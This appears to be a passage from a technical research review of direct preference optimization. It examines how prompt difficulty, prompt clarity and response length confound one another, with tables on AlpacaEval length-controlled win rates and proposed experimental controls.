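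A developer could reasonably start with the information-seeking prompts in TuluDPO, because there are about 104,500 of them and each already has labels for difficulty and quality. The developer would remove pairs whose rejected answer is better than the chosen one, and match the sets being compared on the source of their answers. The benchmark should include both easy and demanding questions on the same subject.

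The set of vague, hard prompts may be difficult to fill if the judge rarely gives both labels to the same prompt. The developer could reverse Lee and colleagues' method by deleting details from clear prompts. Each vague prompt would then have a clear counterpart with the same underlying task. For example, a request for a proof could lose the definition that makes it precise. The developer would need to check that people still considered the task equally hard. They should also define difficulty by the task or a judge's label rather than by mean reward, because deleting details would lower the mean reward.

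Each set would need several runs because the expected effects are small. If scores from repeated runs on one set have a standard deviation of one point, three runs per set would give the average effect of difficulty a standard error of about 0.6 points, small enough to detect a two-point difference. The estimate of how much that effect depends on clarity would have a standard error twice as large. With 5,000 pairs in each set, the 12 runs would take about 2.5 GPU hours, excluding evaluation, at the speed Djuhera and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B.

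None of the studies discussed so far ran this experiment. Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating difficulty, because their prompt sets were fairly similar in subject and wording. But they did not vary clarity, and all their prompts stated their requirements explicitly, so the small disadvantage they found for the hardest prompts belongs in the top row of the table.

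## Separating difficulty from response length

Even in an experiment that varied clarity and difficulty separately, an effect of length could look like an effect of difficulty. Hard prompts may come with longer answers, since a proof takes more words than the name of a capital city. Reward models and language-model judges have tended to prefer long answers. DPO may also train a model to write more if the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones.

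Length matters most for the results of Xiao and colleagues, who measure success mainly by a judge's verdicts. Djuhera and colleagues compare five datasets mostly on benchmarks scored by a program, so a judge's bias towards long answers can have had little direct effect on their scores.

### How DPO learns length

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. In one, a collection of dialogues, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the other, a collection of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made them even longer.

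A difference of 5–8% in the training pairs had therefore grown into a doubling. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' own responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained model wrote. The bias towards length became strong only when the model wrote answers unlike the training data.

The form of the loss may add to the problem. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small change in every token's probability adds up to more in a long answer. Suppose training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, and the chosen response has 400 tokens while the rejected one has 100. The log ratios are −4 and −1, so the margin is −3, and with a β of 0.1 the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.57. If the lengths were swapped, the weight would be 0.43. Pairs with longer chosen responses would then have more influence on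 training. Consistent with this, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that the DPO loss was larger on such pairs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and a modified loss that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

Djuhera and colleagues used a variant of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length. Their description of the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized" is true of that variant but not of the original loss.

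Later work confirms that models learn to give longer answers when trained on human preferences with DPO. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators, and DPO lengthened the answers of both a 0.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding a separate parameter for the annotators' bias towards long answers removed about half of the increase without lowering the judged quality.

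DPO can also make answers shorter, depending on the preference pairs. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the chosen responses were short and the rejected ones long, and the trained model's answers shrank to about 15 words. Length differences in modern datasets can be far larger than those Park and colleagues studied. In the unfiltered preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens for pairs that a GPT model had judged.

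### Reward models and judges

Newer reward models do not all favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect answer and two versions of a correct answer, a concise one averaging 171 words and a wordier one averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often for both versions.

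All five reward models were biased, but in different directions. An older one gave the wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes low enough that a concise wrong answer scored higher. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the bias towards length from the training data went too far. One of the five is RM-RB2, the third reward model that Xiao and colleagues used. Three others are from the second version of the Skywork family. Xiao and colleagues' main reward model is from an earlier version, so the direction of its bias is unknown.

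The choice of judge for the training pairs can also change how long the model's answers are. Geng and colleagues ranked the same kind of answers by the size of the model that wrote them and by GPT-4o's judgments. The model trained on GPT-4o's judgments wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 and had a low length-controlled win rate, probably because the length correction removed the benefit of the extra length.

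### What the length correction can remove

The correction by Dubois and colleagues predicts the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the two models' general quality, $\Delta L$ is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference, and the regression estimates it separately for each tested model. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero removes the middle term, and averaging the resulting predictions over the 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

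If $\phi$ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. Removing it cuts a predicted win probability of 40% to 24%. Because tanh flattens out, a second standard deviation of length would add only another 0.20 to the term.

With this correction, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that it ranks widely different models better, but weaker evidence that it better measures gaps of a few points between two versions of one model. Dubois and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which they told each model to be either concise or detailed. The table shows how many points the detailed answers gained over the concise ones.

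| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 41.4 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The correction removed nearly all of Mixtral's gain, but the last four models kept most or all of theirs. Some of the remaining gain may be real, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one leaves out. The regression cannot separate that information from padding.

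The length correction can also overrate short answers. When Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, an early version of the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The correction covers only length, so a judge's preference for lists or for a certain style still affects the score.

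### Answer lengths after hard and easier prompts

Xiao and colleagues report the average length, in characters, of each model's answers on AlpacaEval 2. Each gap in the next table is the win rate after training on easier prompts minus the win rate after training on the hardest quarter.

| Model | Length before DPO | After hard prompts | After easier prompts | Raw gap | Length-controlled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
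| Tulu | 1,115 | 1,502 | 2,112 | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| Mistral | 1,594 | 1,718 | 2,031 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama | 1,972 | 2,059 | 2,221 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

Correcting for length removes 60% of the raw gap for Tulu and about half for Mistral. For Tulu, it raises the score after hard prompts from 18.8 to 24.2, because those answers are shorter than the baseline's average of 2,049 characters, and lowers the score after easier prompts from 32.1 to 29.5.

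The easier prompts lengthened the answers of all three models about three times as much as the hard prompts did. Xiao and colleagues do not report the lengths of the training pairs, so the reason is unclear. Five competent answers to an easy prompt may differ mainly in detail, and a reward model that scores detailed answers higher would then choose the longest. Answers to a hard prompt may differ more in correctness.

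The remaining gaps of 5.3 and 2.7 points, which are 40% and 51% of the raw gaps, may not be effects of difficulty. When Dubois and colleagues changed only the instruction about detail, larger shares of the gap remained after the correction for four of the six models. The length-controlled gap is also largest for Tulu, whose answers differed most in length, and smallest for Llama, whose answers differed least. An incomplete correction would produce this ordering, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. However, if Tulu's short answers are short because they are incomplete, the correction may have made the gap too small.

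Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that response length is not the whole explanation. They trained Tulu on only the easiest 30% of the prompts and repeated this with two other reward models.

| Reward model | Training prompts | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | all | 36.39 | 39.13 | 2,313 |
| ArmoRM | random 30% | 35.12 | 34.67 | 1,933 |
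| ArmoRM | easiest 30% | 39.45 | 41.34 | 2,032 |
| RM-RB2 | all | 37.59 | 37.83 | 2,045 |
| RM-RB2 | random 30% | 35.03 | 34.26 | 2,044 |
| RM-RB2 | easiest 30% | 40.09 | 41.67 | 2,096 |

With ArmoRM, the easiest prompts gave a higher raw win rate than the full set even though the answers were 281 characters shorter. With RM-RB2, the easiest prompts beat random prompts by 5.1 length-controlled points with answers only 52 characters longer. A judge's preference for longer answers cannot plausibly explain either result.

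The original Skywork reward model gives a less clear result. Keeping the easiest 30% raised Tulu's raw win rate by 9.3 points but its length-controlled rate by only 4.5, which suggests that the answers also became longer.

Length also helps explain why using answers from Llama-3-70B failed to make hard prompts more useful. When these answers replaced the chosen responses for the hardest 40% of prompts, the average length of Tulu's responses rose from 2,101 to 2,659 characters. This fits the earlier suggestion that Tulu was imitating the larger model's style. The raw win rate also fell by 3.5 points, so Tulu's responses were probably worse as well as longer.

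### Does the difficulty score depend on length?

Length may also affect which prompts count as hard. Ranking by mean reward compares scores across prompts, and some prompts need only a few words. In the earlier invented example, the question about Australia's capital has a mean reward of 4 and the proof has 8. If the reward model gives a perfect one-word answer at most 5, the question will rank as harder than the proof even if every answer to it is correct.

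Many UltraFeedback prompts come from FLAN, whose tasks often call for a single label or sentence. If these prompts are concentrated in the hardest quarter, a model trained on that quarter would be trained mostly on short answers, which might explain why its own answers grew so little. Longer training answers could then partly explain the steady improvement from the hardest quarter to the easiest.

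This is only a hypothesis, because Xiao and colleagues do not compare their difficulty score with answer length. The opposite bias would also be consistent with the findings of Fein and colleagues, since a reward model that penalises wordiness might give low scores to prompts that need long answers. But their test compares answers to the same question, and a reward model could show no length bias in that test and still score prompts with short answers lower than other prompts.

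Anyone who has sampled and scored the answers can easily check whether difficulty is related to response length by counting the characters in each answer and computing the correlation between length and mean reward. If the correlation is strong, they could sort the prompts into groups with similar average answer lengths and take the hardest quarter of each group. This hard set would have nearly the same answer lengths as the rest of the data.

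### Selecting pairs by gap or by length

Qi and colleagues, who select the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, tested whether response length explains their results. They trained reward models on different tenths of the Skywork preference data and compared the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.781 |
| Smallest raw gaps, 10% | 0.759 |
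| Smallest length-normalised gaps, 10% | 0.742 |
| Longest pairs, 10% | 0.730 |
| Random 10% | 0.719 |

Choosing the longest pairs improved on random choice by a little over a quarter as much as choosing pairs with small gaps did. Length is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the method works, although each figure appears to come from a single run. The pairs the method selected were somewhat longer than those in the full dataset. Their chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset, and their rejected responses averaged 2,506, compared with 2,337.

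The normalised version divides each response's implicit reward by its length before subtracting. Unlike matching pairs on length, this can change which response scores higher. If the chosen response has an implicit reward of 4 over 400 tokens and the rejected one has 2 over 100 tokens, the raw gap is 2 but the normalised gap is −0.01, so an easy pair is now ranked as hard. The lower accuracy with normalised gaps may therefore come from a worse difficulty ranking, and it does not show that longer pairs are more useful.

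These results also concern pair difficulty and reward model training. They don't show whether a hard prompt would still produce a worse DPO model if its answers were as long as those to an easy prompt. Prompt filters can also confound difficulty with response length. RIP, for instance, requires the rejected response to be fairly long and to have a high reward.

### Controls for a difficulty experiment

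A sound comparison of hard and easy prompts should match the two training sets on the length of the chosen responses and on the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. If only the chosen lengths match, a model trained with DPO could still learn a length preference from one set and not the other. The match has to be close, because answers doubled in length in Park and colleagues' experiment after training on chosen and rejected responses that differed by about four tokens. Researchers should still report the length of the trained models' answers.

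If those lengths differ anyway, the researchers can adjust the loss. Park and colleagues add a term for the length difference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta M+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the margin from before, $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if its chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues used this loss to compare models whose answers had the same average length, and found that the adjusted models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A difficulty experiment could tune $\alpha$ until the models trained on hard and easy prompts write equally long answers, then compare their raw win rates without relying on AlpacaEval's regression.

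Responses of equal length can still differ in other ways that a model could learn as shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes training pairs whose two responses came from different models. A length-normalised loss reduced the length problem, but a simple classifier could still tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones by formatting such as bold text. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%. Taking both responses from the same model, as Xiao and colleagues mostly did, should reduce this problem.

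Matching answers by length can also hide a real benefit of hard prompts. If these prompts help because they teach a model to write out the steps of an argument, longer answers are part of that benefit. Preference labels cannot show whether the extra length makes answers better, because Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same labels fit equally well if long answers are really better or if every annotator is equally biased towards them. Researchers should therefore run the comparison both with and without matching, and include benchmarks on which a program marks the answers. The experiment by Kim and colleagues on prompts with four to six constraints already uses such benchmarks, so a judge's bias towards length cannot explain why the hardest prompts gave slightly worse results.
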